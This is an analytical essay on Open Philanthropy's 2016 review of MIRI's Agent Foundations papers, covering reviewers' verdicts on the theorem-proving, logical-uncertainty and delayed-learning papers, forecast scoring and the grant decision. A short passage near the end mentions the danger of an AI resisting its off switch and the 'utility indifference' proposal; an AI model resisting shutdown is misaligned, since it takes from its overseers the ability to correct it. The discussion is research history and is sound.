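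The advisers could skip the technical questions, so some papers got less technical scrutiny than the number of reviews suggests. Both advisers who read the theorem-proving paper said they were not well qualified to judge its technical merit, so that judgement depended on one external reviewer.

One question on the advisers' form also suited their outlook better than MIRI's. It was about how the work might turn out to be relevant or irrelevant to the safety of "future ML systems", meaning systems built with machine learning. MIRI did not assume that the first very powerful AI would resemble the systems of 2016. Soares thought basic research could help change which kind of AI came first, and believed he was more optimistic about this than the advisers were.

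### Compared with ordinary peer review

NIPS (now NeurIPS), a leading machine learning conference, reviewed 2,425 papers in 2016. *Design and Analysis of the NIPS 2016 Review Process* (Shah, Tabibian and colleagues, 2017) describes the process. Authors and reviewers did not know each other's names. Most papers had six reviewers, who scored technical quality, novelty, potential impact and clarity. Open Philanthropy's external form covered much the same qualities. Authors could reply before the conference made its decisions.

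The reviewers knew they were reading MIRI's work, which could have helped or hurt MIRI depending on what they already thought of it. One external reviewer mentioned glancing at two or three other MIRI papers and finding the problems they addressed similarly unexciting.

Open Philanthropy also gave the reviewers no other papers to compare with MIRI's. It could have mixed in papers by researchers it already respected and hidden all the names, though specialists might still have recognised the authors. NIPS accepted only 568 papers in 2016, about 23% of submissions, so its reviewers were presumably unimpressed by a lot of work from ordinary university departments. An external reviewer who called a MIRI paper unimpressive might have said the same of most papers in the field. The question about graduate students partly made up for this, because reviewers had to answer it with an estimate in months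 of work.

Open Philanthropy made its decision before MIRI could answer the reviews. Soares replied in September 2016, saying among other things that MIRI had added clarifications to a proof that one reviewer thought had serious gaps. Shah and colleagues found that reviewers at NIPS changed their scores little after reading authors' replies, so an earlier written reply might not have helped MIRI much. But conference authors can write only a short reply, and MIRI thought its reasoning needed long conversations. Dewey had those conversations, while the external reviewers had only the papers and, in some cases, a link to MIRI's explanation of why the work mattered.

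Luck also affects whether a paper is accepted. In 2014, NIPS had two committees review 166 of the same papers, and they disagreed about whether to accept 43 of them, or 25.9%. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023) reports that the conference repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers and found a disagreement rate of 23.0%. Each committee accepted only about 23% of the papers, so these rates mean that roughly half of the papers one committee accepted would have been rejected by the other.

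Reviewers of grant proposals do not agree much either. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) attributes this mostly to reviewers caring about different aspects of a proposal, not to incompetence. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites an average reliability of 0.34 for a single reviewer across 48 studies, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. If that figure applied to MIRI's reviewers, the average of two independent reviews would have a reliability of 2 × 0.34 / (1 + 0.34), or about 0.51. So Open Philanthropy could not put much weight on the two external reviews of any one paper. It could be more confident about a pattern across all seven papers, as long as the reviewers did not share a misunderstanding, such as failing to see why MIRI cared about logical uncertainty. Adding more reviewers with the same misunderstanding would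 not have corrected it.

Reviewing one paper at a time created another problem. *Inductive Coherence* describes how to respect logic, so that two statements known to exclude each other never get probabilities that add up to more than 1. *Asymptotic Convergence* describes how to learn from patterns, so that after seeing enough digits of pi, a reasoner would consider a distant digit equally likely to be a 5 or a 3. Soares did not find either paper particularly compelling by itself. MIRI was interested in the fact that the simple methods of doing these two things seemed incompatible, and its attempts to reconcile them led to logical induction.

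The forms had no question about the two papers together. The external form for *Asymptotic Convergence* linked to a MIRI blog post about both, but the published form for *Inductive Coherence* had no such link. External reviewers could find an earlier paper that MIRI had missed or a mistake in either proof, but it was hard for them to notice that the main result was the conflict between the two methods. The advisers had a better chance, since they could share their views and spend a day discussing the whole agenda.

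Beckstead seems to have known that the review might not work. Before sending out the papers, he asked MIRI to predict what the reviewers would say and to state which results Open Philanthropy should take seriously. This made it harder for either side to reinterpret the reviews afterwards. He also invited Soares to tell him if the whole review seemed like a waste of time, and to suggest something better. Open Philanthropy later wrote that it had seen no compelling alternative beyond what it was already doing, such as talking at length with MIRI's staff and other safety researchers.

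## 2016: what the reviewers said about each paper

The reviewers liked the paper on theorem proving best of the three whose reviews Open Philanthropy published. It also addresses the easiest problem to explain.

### Trusting the next version

*Proof-producing reflection for HOL* (Fallenstein and Kumar, 2015) explains its goal with the example of an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but can replace itself with a newer version. The system could demand a formal proof that each new version is safe, and check the proof before installing it. This is fairly simple if no update may change the proof checker, because people can verify the checker once. If updates may change it too, anyone proving the first version safe has to show that every version it might approve is also safe. They know only that each of those versions came with a proof, so they need to be able to reason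 that whatever has a proof is true.

Logicians call this a reflection principle. For a false statement such as 0 = 1, it becomes "if 0 = 1 has a proof, then 0 = 1", which amounts to "0 = 1 has no proof" and so means that the system never contradicts itself. Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that a consistent system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic cannot prove this about itself. A system that could prove all its own proofs reliable would therefore be inconsistent, and its proofs would be worthless.

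A stronger system can still be used to justify trusting a weaker one. Fallenstein and Kumar worked in higher-order logic (HOL), a formal language in which computers can check proofs. They used a copy of HOL inside HOL and gave the outer one an extra assumption, that a "strongly inaccessible cardinal" exists. This is an infinite size too large to reach by taking all the subsets of a smaller set, or by combining a smaller number of smaller sets. Set theorists often study this assumption, although the usual axioms of mathematics cannot prove it. A set this large can contain a model of the inner HOL, a collection of objects for which all its axioms are true, so anything proved in the inner HOL is true in the model. Fallenstein and Kumar wrote a program to prove that a statement about the model means the same as its counterpart outside, so the counterpart can be proved in the outer HOL.

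The inner HOL lacks the extra assumption, so it cannot prove a third copy sound in the same way. Fallenstein and Kumar dealt with this by adding more assumptions. HOL with one inaccessible cardinal can prove that HOL with none is sound, HOL with two can prove that HOL with one is sound, and so on. An operating system that has to remain safe through three updates would start with a safety proof that assumes three cardinals. The proofs for the second, third and fourth versions could then assume two, one and none.

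Fixing the number of updates in advance would be awkward, so they made it a variable. Each new version must come with a proof that, for any number *t*, it will stay safe through *t* updates if *t* nested cardinals exist. Trusting a successor uses up one cardinal, but the successor also has one fewer update to survive, so every version can use the same rule.

Their program has about 1,800 lines of code. According to MIRI, writing it revealed difficulties missed in earlier theoretical work. They did not build the operating system or any other program that replaces itself.

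The external reviewer called the results "an important milestone" and the paper exceptionally well written. As far as the reviewer knew, nobody had previously built such a tower of trust, to any height, in a general-purpose logic that computers can check. The project needed knowledge of the foundations of mathematics and skill in building software, and the reviewer guessed that about 20 people in the world could start on something like it immediately. Those people could probably finish the programming in well under a year, but the reviewer thought it harder to predict how long the design would take.

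The reviewer's main reservation was that nobody had tried the method on a real case, so it might fail at scale in ways hard to foresee. The authors also did not seem to have written a proof checker that runs inside HOL, which a self-updating program would need. Experts already knew that a system needs levels of some kind to check its own proofs, and Bruno Barras had used inaccessible cardinals for this in another theorem prover, so the new parts were the connection to self-updating software and the working implementation. The reviewer wanted a follow-up project on one specific piece of software.

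Soares agreed with all this. Kumar was leading a follow-up project funded by the Future of Life Institute, but it was going slowly because HOL itself needed work. Soares added that MIRI wanted to encourage developers of verification software to make tools that could handle self-modifying systems, and did not want to build an AI out of theorem provers.

Both advisers doubted that the problem would arise in real AI. One expected advanced systems to judge their own reliability from experience, as people do, and thought Gödel's theorem would probably not be a problem for such a system. This adviser still called the paper "a meaningful step forward" on MIRI's own terms and considered it about as promising as other safety research, such as the proposals to the Future of Life Institute. They gave the paper no credit for the tower idea, which Fallenstein had proposed earlier, because the idea had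 not appeared in peer-reviewed work. Soares pointed out that it had appeared in peer-reviewed work at a conference in 2014.

The other adviser thought the paper seemed the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, but was "really unexcited about this as safety research". The adviser argued that real agents would use logic when it helped and rules of thumb otherwise, and that people might build tool AIs that were not agents. Even for an AI that did reason by proving theorems, the adviser saw easier solutions. Its designers could give it enough extra axioms to last a large, fixed number of generations, or let it improve only certain parts of itself.

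Soares replied that MIRI had tried improving separate parts and found that it did not help. He said a fixed number of generations would help in a sense, but MIRI hoped to learn something by finding out why the best existing models of reasoning could not handle reasoners that think about themselves. It was not trying to protect an actual theorem-proving robot from running out of axioms. He also argued that a rule of thumb approximates some ideal method, and if the ideal method fails, the approximation probably won't work well either. As for tools, he thought the research mattered about equally whether or not the AI was an agent, and he suspected a misunderstanding.

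His argument about rules of thumb is weaker than it looks, because he also agreed with the first adviser that principled reasoning with probabilities would probably avoid the same obstacle. He noted that people more or less manage to trust themselves. If so, a practical AI may be approximating an ideal that works. MIRI wanted to turn that intuition into mathematics, which is a reasonable aim, but it makes a paper about proofs less directly useful.

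### The odds on a distant digit of pi

The other two papers are about logical uncertainty. Nobody knows whether the 10<sup>100</sup>th decimal digit of pi is a 7, and a sensible person would put the chance at about 10%. Standard probability theory does not allow that answer, because the digit follows from the definition of pi. MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* (2016) gives a more practical example, in which a program has to choose between two methods of sorting a list. Running both would show which is faster, but would waste the time that choosing the faster one was meant to save.

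The standard rules require a reasoner to know every logical consequence. According to *Logical Induction* (2016), a later MIRI paper, this point goes back at least to the mathematician I. J. Good in 1950, and the philosopher Ian Hacking proposed weaker rules in 1967.

In *Inductive Coherence*, Garrabrant and his colleagues started from the usual definition of a "coherent" assignment of probabilities. It has two rules:

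- Every theorem has probability 1.
- If two statements provably cannot both be true, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their probabilities.

Running a computation to the end in effect proves what its output is, so if the digit is a 7, then "the digit is a 7" is a theorem and must have probability 1. No program can follow both of these rules for every statement, because it would have to recognise every theorem.

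Requiring coherence only in the limit is too weak a compromise for a program that revises its probabilities in rounds. The program could give the statement about pi any probability, such as 3% or 99.9%, until it had finished calculating the digit, and then switch to 0 or 1. It would still be coherent in the limit, but its earlier probabilities would be useless as estimates.

Garrabrant and his colleagues therefore looked at lists of statements instead of single ones, and considered the probability that the program gives the *n*th statement in round *n*. A method is inductively coherent if it meets three conditions:

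- The probability it gives to a contradiction approaches 0.
- If every statement in a list provably implies the next, the probability of the *n*th statement in round *n* settles down to some value.
- If there are three lists, and for every *n* it is provable that exactly one of the three *n*th statements is true, then their probabilities in round *n* add up to a number that approaches 1.

Another program has to be able to write out the lists fairly quickly, but the proofs can be any length. This makes the conditions demanding, because if the length of the proof about the *n*th statement grows much faster than *n*, the method has to follow the pattern long before it can find the proof.

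For example, the first of the three lists could contain only theorems, and the other two only "0 = 1". Exactly one statement in each trio would then be true, so the three probabilities must add up to nearly 1 in late rounds. The probability of "0 = 1" approaches 0, so the method's probabilities for the theorems must approach 1 as the theorems come up, even if it has not proved them.

A similar argument applies to ten lists, one for each possible value of the 10<sup>*n*</sup>th digit of pi. In late rounds the ten probabilities have to add up to about 100%. But Garrabrant and his colleagues had no reason to expect each one to be 10%, because a method that gave 7 a 91% chance and every other digit 1% would also add up to 100%.

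"Inductive Coherence" proves that an inductively coherent method exists by modifying one that Abram Demski, a co-author, had published in 2012. The method draws random computer programs and treats their outputs as claims about mathematics. It accepts a program's claims if it can find no contradiction between them and the claims it has already accepted. A statement's probability is the chance that it ends up among the accepted claims. In round *n* the method considers proofs up to 2<sup>*n*</sup> symbols long. In round 10 the limit is 1,024 symbols, and even a two-symbol alphabet has about 10<sup>308</sup> strings of that length.

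One external reviewer, who was working on related questions, thought that the theorems seemed correct and the paper was clear, but did not find it very interesting. The reviewer had five objections:

- It was unclear why these were the right conditions. Why should anyone care about lists in which each statement implies the next?
- The running time was doubly exponential, which means that the exponent itself grows exponentially.
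- Somebody who had to act after a few rounds would have no assurance that the current probability was close to its final value.
- Some statements can be neither proved nor refuted, and the paper gave no reason to think that their final probabilities would be useful.
- There was no obvious way to include what a reasoner already believed.

The reviewer correctly suspected that no program could decide whether a probability was already close to its final value. With such a program, you could run the method until its probability for a statement was within 0.25 of the final value. Every theorem would then have a probability of at least 0.75 and every refutable statement at most 0.25, and logicians know that no program can separate the two in this way. But the same argument applies to any method whose probabilities become coherent in the limit, so it is a good reason to doubt the whole approach,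 but not to prefer another paper that takes it.

Soares did not answer these objections one by one in his published replies. He quoted only a closing remark from this review, that MIRI's researchers were smart but had "no real computer science sensibilities". He said MIRI deliberately chose questions that did not suit the field's established methods, because it hoped some important problems were neglected for that reason and not because they were hard.

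The other external reviewer thought the paper's approach was defensible but was "not extremely impressed", and acknowledged that others might feel differently. They wanted natural examples in which the new method gave sensible probabilities and older methods did not. They also objected that a method that searches through all proofs would take far too long to reach any reasonable probability.

Soares agreed that the lack of examples was a weakness and supplied one. Peano arithmetic, the standard formal theory of whole numbers, has infinitely many axioms. Some earlier methods treated these as separate guesses. If each had a 90% chance of being true, the chance that the first 100 were all true would be 0.9<sup>100</sup>, or about 0.003%, and the chance for the whole infinite set would be zero, so such a method cannot reason from the axioms of arithmetic. The new method gives a positive probability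 to all the axioms being true together.

He was less worried about speed. The best existing theories of ideal learning describe methods that no computer could carry out even with unlimited time. Compared with those, he wrote, "doubly exponential" mainly means "computable", and he considered that progress. That is a fair answer if the goal is a theory, but the reviewers had taken the paper's opening literally. It describes the problem as estimating results that require too much computation to obtain exactly, and the proposed method would require vastly more computation than most of those results.

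Only one adviser's review of this paper was published. The adviser thought the paper was better written than most conference submissions, but mainly objected that inductive coherence was about strength and not safety. In the adviser's view, an AI that misses a pattern can be safe if it knows how uncertain it is, while an inductively coherent AI might be certain of something false today, as long as it would correct the mistake after more thought. The adviser preferred research on actual systems, and thought good research on the reliability of reasoning would resemble recent work on Q-learning, a common way of training an AI by trial and error. Q-learning tends to overestimate how good the AI's situation is, and researchers had found a fix that also improved performance.

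Soares agreed that this was worth working on, but he expected the many existing machine learning researchers to do it without MIRI's help. He thought the real disagreement was about whether basic research could change how people build AI, and whether that was necessary.

The adviser also noticed that MIRI had two notions of good reasoning that it could not reconcile. The adviser was "still not super optimistic" but could imagine becoming more excited about this. So at least one reader saw what MIRI considered the main result, although they had learned of it from MIRI's blog post, not from the paper.

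### Learning from results that arrive late

In *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor (2016) addressed the part of the pi problem that inductive coherence leaves out. They wanted a method that would give a statement a 10% chance of being true if the results of many small computations showed that about 10% of similar statements had been true.

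The framework comes from online learning, the study of how to make a series of predictions while learning from the results. A learner has access to a set of forecasters, which are rules for making predictions. Each prediction has a loss, such as the square of its error. The learner's regret is its total loss minus that of the forecaster that turned out best. If the learner's total loss over 1,000 rounds is 120 and the best forecaster's is 100, the regret is 20, or 0.02 per round. Researchers usually want the regret per round to shrink towards zero.

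The delay is how long the learner waits to find out whether a prediction was right. Big computations take longer than small ones, so the delays in this problem grow without limit. Quanrud and Khashabi's *Online Learning with Adversarial Delays* had shown that standard methods have a regret of at most about √*D*, where *D* is the sum of all the delays. If every result takes 100 rounds to arrive, then after a million rounds √*D* is 10,000, or 0.01 per round, and the per-round figure keeps shrinking. But if the result of round 1 takes one round, that of round 2 takes two, and so on, √*D* stays at about 0.7 per round no matter how long the learner continues, so the guarantee is no longer useful.

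With even longer delays, no method can succeed. One external reviewer gave an example in which the result of round *n* arrives after *e*<sup>*n*</sup> rounds. By round one million, the learner has seen the results of only the first 13 rounds and can't tell which forecaster to trust.

Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor gave a more interesting example, in which the learner gets plenty of results but is misled by them. In a simple version, a computer tosses a fair coin, and the outcome determines the results of the next 10 computations. It tosses again for the next 100, again for the next 1,000, and so on. The learner sees the results of each batch only after the batch ends. Of the three forecasters, "Heads" always gives heads a 100% chance, "Tails" gives it 0%, and "Fair" gives it 50%, which is the best anyone can do.

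A reviewer asked why the paper had not used the simplest standard method, the exponentially weighted average. This method averages the forecasters' predictions and gives each one a weight of *e*<sup>−*L*</sup>, where *L* is its total loss so far. Suppose the coin lands heads, tails, heads, and the loss is the squared error. These are the total losses after each batch:

| Batch | Coin | Heads | Tails | Fair | Weighted average |
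|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 rounds | heads | 0 | 10 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 100 rounds | tails | 100 | 10 | 27.5 | 95 |
| 1,000 rounds | heads | 100 | 1,010 | 277.5 | 1,095 |

After the first batch, Heads has no losses and almost all the weight, so the average gives heads a 96% chance for the next 100 rounds. The coin lands tails. Tails now has the smallest loss, so the average gives heads about a one in 80 million chance for the next 1,000 rounds. The coin lands heads. The method treats 100 copies of one coin toss as 100 separate pieces of evidence, so after every batch it assigns almost all the probability to the coin landing the same way again. It is right half the time and loses about 0.5 points a round on average, twice as much as Fair. Soares said the example was designed to make this method fail. Giving old losses less weight does not help, because it is the latest batch that misleads the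 learner.

The algorithm in the paper, EvOp, avoids the mistake by ignoring most of the evidence. When it compares two forecasters, it picks a round in which they disagree, waits for the result, and only then picks another. In the coin example, it would count at most one round from each batch. If the counted rounds come up heads, tails, heads, then Heads loses 1 point, Tails loses 2 and Fair loses 0.75, so Fair is already ahead. EvOp roughly follows the forecaster that does best in its worst comparison with any other.

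Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor proved that EvOp's loss gets closer and closer to that of a "Bayes-optimal" forecaster, one whose predictions have the lowest possible expected loss given everything observed so far. The theorem has strong conditions:

- The set of forecasters must already include a Bayes-optimal one, at least for the part of the sequence in question.
- The results that this forecaster predicts must all arrive eventually.
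- The loss must be "strongly convex", meaning roughly that it curves upwards like a parabola, so that there is a single best prediction.

EvOp can also be extremely slow. In the coin example, it would need more than 10<sup>20</sup> rounds to see 20 tosses. The paper includes a general limit on how long EvOp takes, but the authors wrote that calling this limit weak "is an understatement". They proved the theorem for outcomes that are partly random, while the digits of pi are not random. They expected a similar theorem to hold for sequences that look random to any fast forecaster, but had no satisfactory definition of such a sequence.

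### The gaps in the proof

The reviewer who asked about the weighted average also found problems in the proof. The main theorem depends on a lemma (Lemma 7 in the version under review) that a Bayes-optimal forecaster may have bad luck in some comparisons but will never fall too far behind. The proof treats the forecaster's luck as a series of fair bets, in which gains and losses cancel on average.

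The reviewer doubted that the bets were fair. The proof defined what was known before each bet in a way that seemed to depend on the total number of bets, which might depend on later results. For example, if a coin-tossing game ends at the first tails, anyone who knows that there will be a tenth toss also knows that the ninth landed heads, so a bet on the ninth toss is not fair.

The proof also misused a limit on the probability of bad luck. The limit applies to any threshold chosen in advance, but the proof used a threshold that depended on the random number of bets so far. The reviewer showed that if you can choose the threshold afterwards, you can set it equal to whatever the total turned out to be. The total then always reaches it, even though the formula gives a probability below 1. The reviewer also wanted a proof that the sequence of bets was a Markov chain, meaning that each step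 depends on the past only through the current state. The same problems affected a second lemma. The reviewer suspected that the authors could repair the proof "with considerable effort".

Soares conceded that the proof was "a bit lax". Jessica Taylor wrote a note confirming that what is known before each bet depends only on earlier observations and that the sequence is a Markov chain, and the authors added these clarifications to the paper. In the revised version, whether EvOp uses a round depends only on results already observed, so the choice reveals nothing about that round's result. As the reviewer had suggested for the threshold, the revised proof calculates the chance of bad luck separately for each possible number of bets and adds these chances together. The sum is finite because EvOp gives the forecaster being evaluated a slight advantage that grows with every bet. For example, if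 the chance starts at 0.1% and falls by a tenth with each further bet, the total is 1%.

The revised proof still has a small error. EvOp makes separate comparisons for forecasters that disagree by at least 1, at least 1/2, at least 1/3 and so on. The limit on bad luck is loosest when the disagreement is small, but the proof applies the limit for a disagreement of 1 to every case. The theorem still holds because, although the correct limit for a disagreement of 1/*m* is larger by a factor of roughly *m*<sup>2</sup>, another part of EvOp's scoring makes the chance shrink exponentially as *m* grows, so the total is finite.

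The reviewer was therefore right about the proof as written, but the main theorem was correct. For a funder, the episode is weak evidence that MIRI was careless but had good judgement. Soares had told Nick Beckstead beforehand that he would be "quite surprised" if anyone called the result incorrect.

### How hard, and how useful

This paper's two external reviewers disagreed about how hard its results would be to reproduce. The one who found the gaps thought a postdoctoral researcher or junior professor with the right background could get the results in a couple of weeks, but would need a month or two to write a correct proof. The other thought any competent graduate student with some mathematical maturity could do it "in a day or two".

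The shorter estimate is hard to believe. The reviewer who gave it justified it by saying that the paper only showed that the algorithm finishes in a finite time, which is easy. But the main theorem is that EvOp's predictions approach the best possible ones, as the same reviewer correctly wrote in the summary. The longer estimate came from someone who had read the proof closely enough to find the mistakes. Even so, Soares called the review with the shorter estimate "quite good" and agreed that the algorithm was easy to come up with.

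This reviewer also questioned the argument for abandoning the usual definition of regret. In the coin example, Fair looks bad after every batch because either Heads or Tails has just been right about most of the rounds so far. The reviewer correctly pointed out that if regret compares *expected* losses, Fair is the best forecaster and has no regret. But the weighted average's expected loss is still about twice Fair's, so there was still a problem for EvOp to solve.

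Both external reviewers thought the paper too far removed from practice. The reviewer who checked the proof found it "self-defeating" to assume unlimited computing power to answer a question about having too little of it. This reviewer also listed relevant earlier work that the paper had omitted or described wrongly. For example, the paper cited one result as needing a limit on the delays when it did not. Soares admitted that the notation was more unusual than necessary, because MIRI's researchers "aren't natives to this subfield". He defended the strange set-up because MIRI wanted a method that could observe the results of all possible programs as they came in and learn to predict whichever ones were predictable. He thought the paper's result was small but less trivial than the reviewer had recognised.

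The adviser who reviewed the paper reached a similar view for a different reason. When delays are large, the learner sees the results of short computations first and then has to predict long ones, which may be different. The adviser thought this was the real difficulty and that the paper assumed it away by positing a forecaster that is already optimal for every computation, since such a forecaster will do well in whatever order the results arrive. In the adviser's view, the paper's results therefore did not address the problem of logical uncertainty "very much at all". The paper's guarantee was to match the best forecaster's loss on each prediction, instead of only on average. The adviser could imagine that this made the mathematics harder, but could not see why it mattered. Soares answered that MIRI needed this unusual guarantee for the problem it cared about.

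This is probably the most damaging criticism of the paper. It accepts that logical uncertainty is worth studying, and it would still apply if EvOp were fast. Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor had acknowledged part of it, writing that they did not know how to make a learner follow the best available forecaster when none was optimal.

The adviser had to guess why MIRI thought logical uncertainty mattered for safety, and suggested several reasons. Soares said his main reason was that an AI is more likely to be safe if people understand how it reasons, and that to understand this well, they need a theory of how to reason about things that take too much computation to work out. The adviser considered this a valid reason, but did not think it made logical uncertainty especially important. In *MIRI update and fundraising case*, Soares said the wider disagreement with Open Philanthropy's advisers came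 partly from MIRI's relative pessimism about making advanced AI safe with anything like existing machine learning, unless somebody found methods with a firmer basis in theory.

### The verdicts together

Before the reviews began, Soares estimated how likely the external reviewers were to call each paper good, bad or "meh". He gave the theorem-proving paper a 10% chance of "good", and its one external review was better than he expected. He gave *Inductive Coherence* a 60% chance of "meh", which is roughly how it was received. He gave the paper on delays only an 8% chance of "good" and predicted that people would complain about its neglect of standard simplifications from online learning, as two of its three reviewers did. He also wrote that MIRI found that paper exciting mostly in combination with *Inductive Coherence*, so he did not invent this defense of the two papers after the reviews,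 when he used it again. But his accurate low forecasts show only that he understood how the papers would look to outsiders, not that the papers were better than they looked.

The unpublished reviews of Vadim Kosoy's draft were very mixed. Soares had been especially unsure about it, expecting many readers to give up on the writing and a few to think the mathematics "pretty neat".

The table below separates comments in the published reviews on the quality of the work from comments on its relevance. External reviewers considered its relevance to understanding good reasoning, and advisers considered its relevance to making AI safe.

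| Paper | Reviewer | Technical quality | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem proving | External | New and exceptionally well written | An important milestone, but untested in practice |
| Theorem proving | Adviser | Not qualified to judge, but a nice solution | About as promising as other safety research |
| Theorem proving | Adviser | Not qualified to judge, but seems impressive | Less promising than usual |
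| *Inductive Coherence* | External | Clear, and the theorems seem correct | Not very useful for the problems behind it |
| *Inductive Coherence* | External | Defensible, but could be clearer | No strong case that it helps in practice |
| *Inductive Coherence* | Adviser | Better written than most conference papers | No special relevance, or less promising than usual |
| Unbounded delays | External | Gaps in the proof, probably fixable | Vaguely relevant |
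| Unbounded delays | External | Well written in general, but not rigorous enough | Sheds no significant light |
| Unbounded delays | Adviser | Reasonable quality, but not very new or difficult | No special relevance, or less promising than usual |

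## August 2016: from the reviews to a grant of $500,000

### The verdict

After the reviews and the day of discussion, Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made relatively little progress on the Agent Foundations agenda, and that the agenda had little potential to make advanced AI safer compared with other research that Open Philanthropy might fund. It was less sure of the second conclusion, because some of its advisers thought a version of MIRI's approach could be very valuable if somebody pursued it effectively. These conclusions were mainly the opinions of Beckstead, Dewey and Karnofsky.

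The advisers generally did not think that solving the problems MIRI worked on was crucial. Some thought that solutions would help but would be hard to find. The advisers agreed most firmly that MIRI's work was especially unlikely to be useful if somebody built transformative AI with deep learning within 20 years.

Reviewers inside and outside Open Philanthropy found most of the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive, with the theorem-proving paper as the main exception. Summarizing the advisers' discussion, Open Philanthropy compared the five results together to what "an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student" might produce in one to three years. The advisers thought a supervised student would get substantially more done.

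This comparison is harsh. MIRI spent $1.65 million in 2015, so it probably spent around $2.5 million in the 18 months that produced the five results. But it also did other work in that time, and Open Philanthropy had asked it to favour newer staff, so a donor cannot use the comparison to judge what MIRI's whole budget bought. Even Gregory Lewis, who criticized MIRI at length in the comments on its October 2016 fundraising post, thought the remark was out of place because the papers were only a selection.

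Donors could check Open Philanthropy's verdict on progress against the nine published reviews. Its verdict on relevance was harder to check because the reviews contain individual advisers' opinions of each paper, and Open Philanthropy did not explain how it got from those opinions to a judgement of the whole agenda. It said it planned to write more about this later.

### Forecasts of bad reviews

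Before the reviews came in, MIRI told Open Philanthropy that reviewers probably wouldn't be impressed without far more conversation than they had time for, and that this would be true whether or not MIRI had made real progress.

Beckstead had asked for predictions in the form of probabilities. These are the ones that Soares gave for the external reviews of the three published papers:

| Paper | Bad | Meh | Good | What the external reviewers thought |
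|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% | 60% | 20% | Two lukewarm reviews |
| *Asymptotic Convergence* | 35% | 57% | 8% | Two mostly negative reviews, one of which found gaps in the proof |
| Theorem proving | 25% | 65% | 10% | One very favourable review |

The Brier score is a common way to grade such forecasts. For each review, you count the reviewer's verdict as 1 and the other two as 0, subtract each forecast probability from these numbers, square the differences and add the squares. A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst scores 2. If both reviews of *Inductive Coherence* count as "meh", Soares scores 0.2² + 0.4² + 0.2² = 0.24 on each. If both reviews of *Asymptotic Convergence* count as "bad", he scores about 0.75 on each. He scores 1.3 on the theorem-proving paper, because he gave "good" only a 10% chance.

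Soares's average over the five reviews is 0.66. Someone who knew nothing and gave each verdict a one in three chance would have averaged 0.67. The reviewer who found the gaps thought they could probably be fixed, and if that review counts as "meh", Soares's average improves to 0.57. Five reviews are too few to judge his forecasting, and he had warned Beckstead that he had not thought very hard about the numbers. His largest error was being too pessimistic about the theorem-proving paper.

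He did better at predicting what reviewers would say. He expected most readers of *Inductive Coherence* to find it well written and correct, but to wonder whether the mathematics was hard and what it was for. The reviewers' comments were close to this. He did not expect them to find serious technical flaws, but one found gaps in a proof.

### When a predicted bad review is weak evidence

A review is evidence about MIRI's progress only to the extent that the reviewer would have reacted differently if the progress had been different, so even a perfect forecast of the bad reviews would not have shown that they were uninformative.

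Suppose a donor thinks there is an even chance that MIRI has made real progress. (The numbers in this example are invented.) If reviewers would be unimpressed 90% of the time when the progress is real and 95% of the time when it is not, then by Bayes' rule an unimpressed review should lower the donor's estimate only slightly, from 50% to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.95), or about 49%. But if reviewers would be unimpressed by real progress only 30% of the time, the same review should lower the estimate to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.95), or 24%.

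MIRI claimed that the first case applied. Soares's forecasts cannot show whether it did, because someone who thought the papers were poor would also have predicted poor reviews.

His forecasts for the technical advisers are more informative. Beckstead asked him separately how the advisers would rate each paper's progress on MIRI's own agenda, regardless of whether the agenda was good. Soares gave "good" a 45% chance for *Inductive Coherence* and 50% for the theorem-proving paper. He therefore did not think the advisers were bound to be unimpressed, so their doubts should count for more. Suppose an adviser would call real progress "good" 45% of the time, as Soares expected, and would call a paper without real progress "good" 15% of the time, again an invented figure. If the chance of real progress starts at 50%, it should fall to 0.55 / (0.55 + 0.85), or about 39%, when an adviser does not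 call the paper "good".

In the published reviews, both advisers who read the theorem-proving paper credited it with some progress, while the advisers who reviewed the other two papers thought those papers did little to overcome the obstacles MIRI had in mind. MIRI's defence is therefore stronger against the external reviews than against the advisers' reviews of the work on logical uncertainty.

Soares later said that he and Open Philanthropy had misunderstood each other about this. As he remembered it, he had tried to say that the papers were poor evidence about MIRI's technical output, whoever read them. He thought Open Philanthropy had heard only that the *external* reviews would be poor evidence. MIRI was surprised when Open Philanthropy gave significant weight in its decision to the advisers' reviews of the same papers, and Open Philanthropy had not expected that reaction.

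He also said that the proof in *Asymptotic Convergence* had taken less than a week. He thought the impressive part was Scott Garrabrant noticing that the paper's method conflicted with the one in *Inductive Coherence*. The reviewers had mostly evaluated the easier step of getting from that insight to a proof.

Lewis found it strange that MIRI had submitted such papers, since outsiders worried most about the technical quality of its work. He would have sent the papers that academics would admire most. Soares answered that MIRI had released only ten papers on its technical agendas between January 2015 and March 2016, and that Open Philanthropy's requirements narrowed the choice further. If he had wanted only to impress, he might have picked the paper on the grain of truth problem, which Open Philanthropy had turned down, and one by Andrew Critch on how programs with limited computing power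 can cooperate without being exploited.

This is a reasonable explanation for the choice of papers. But if Soares was right that they were poor evidence, his argument removes a reason to doubt MIRI without giving donors a new reason to trust it.

### Whether the reviewers judged the theory

Yudkowsky expected reviewers to be unimpressed for a different reason. He thought the most useful work posed problems clearly and would look simple. His example was an AI's off switch. People used to joke that it might be dangerous to be the person holding the switch. Then Stuart Armstrong of the Future of Humanity Institute proposed "utility indifference", which roughly means giving an AI goals that are served equally well whether or not anyone switches it off. Yudkowsky and Benja Fallenstein noticed that the proposal did not work, but Yudkowsky still thought it was a great advance on the joke, because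 anyone who had read it would know there was an unsolved problem. If one of MIRI's own solutions looked hard, he took this as a sign that MIRI was "flailing around" in a subject it did not yet understand.

The external reviewer of the theorem-proving paper was impressed partly because so few people could have written it. If Yudkowsky was right, reviewers admired the wrong paper, because the difficulty of writing it was not a sign that it would help anyone build a safe AI.

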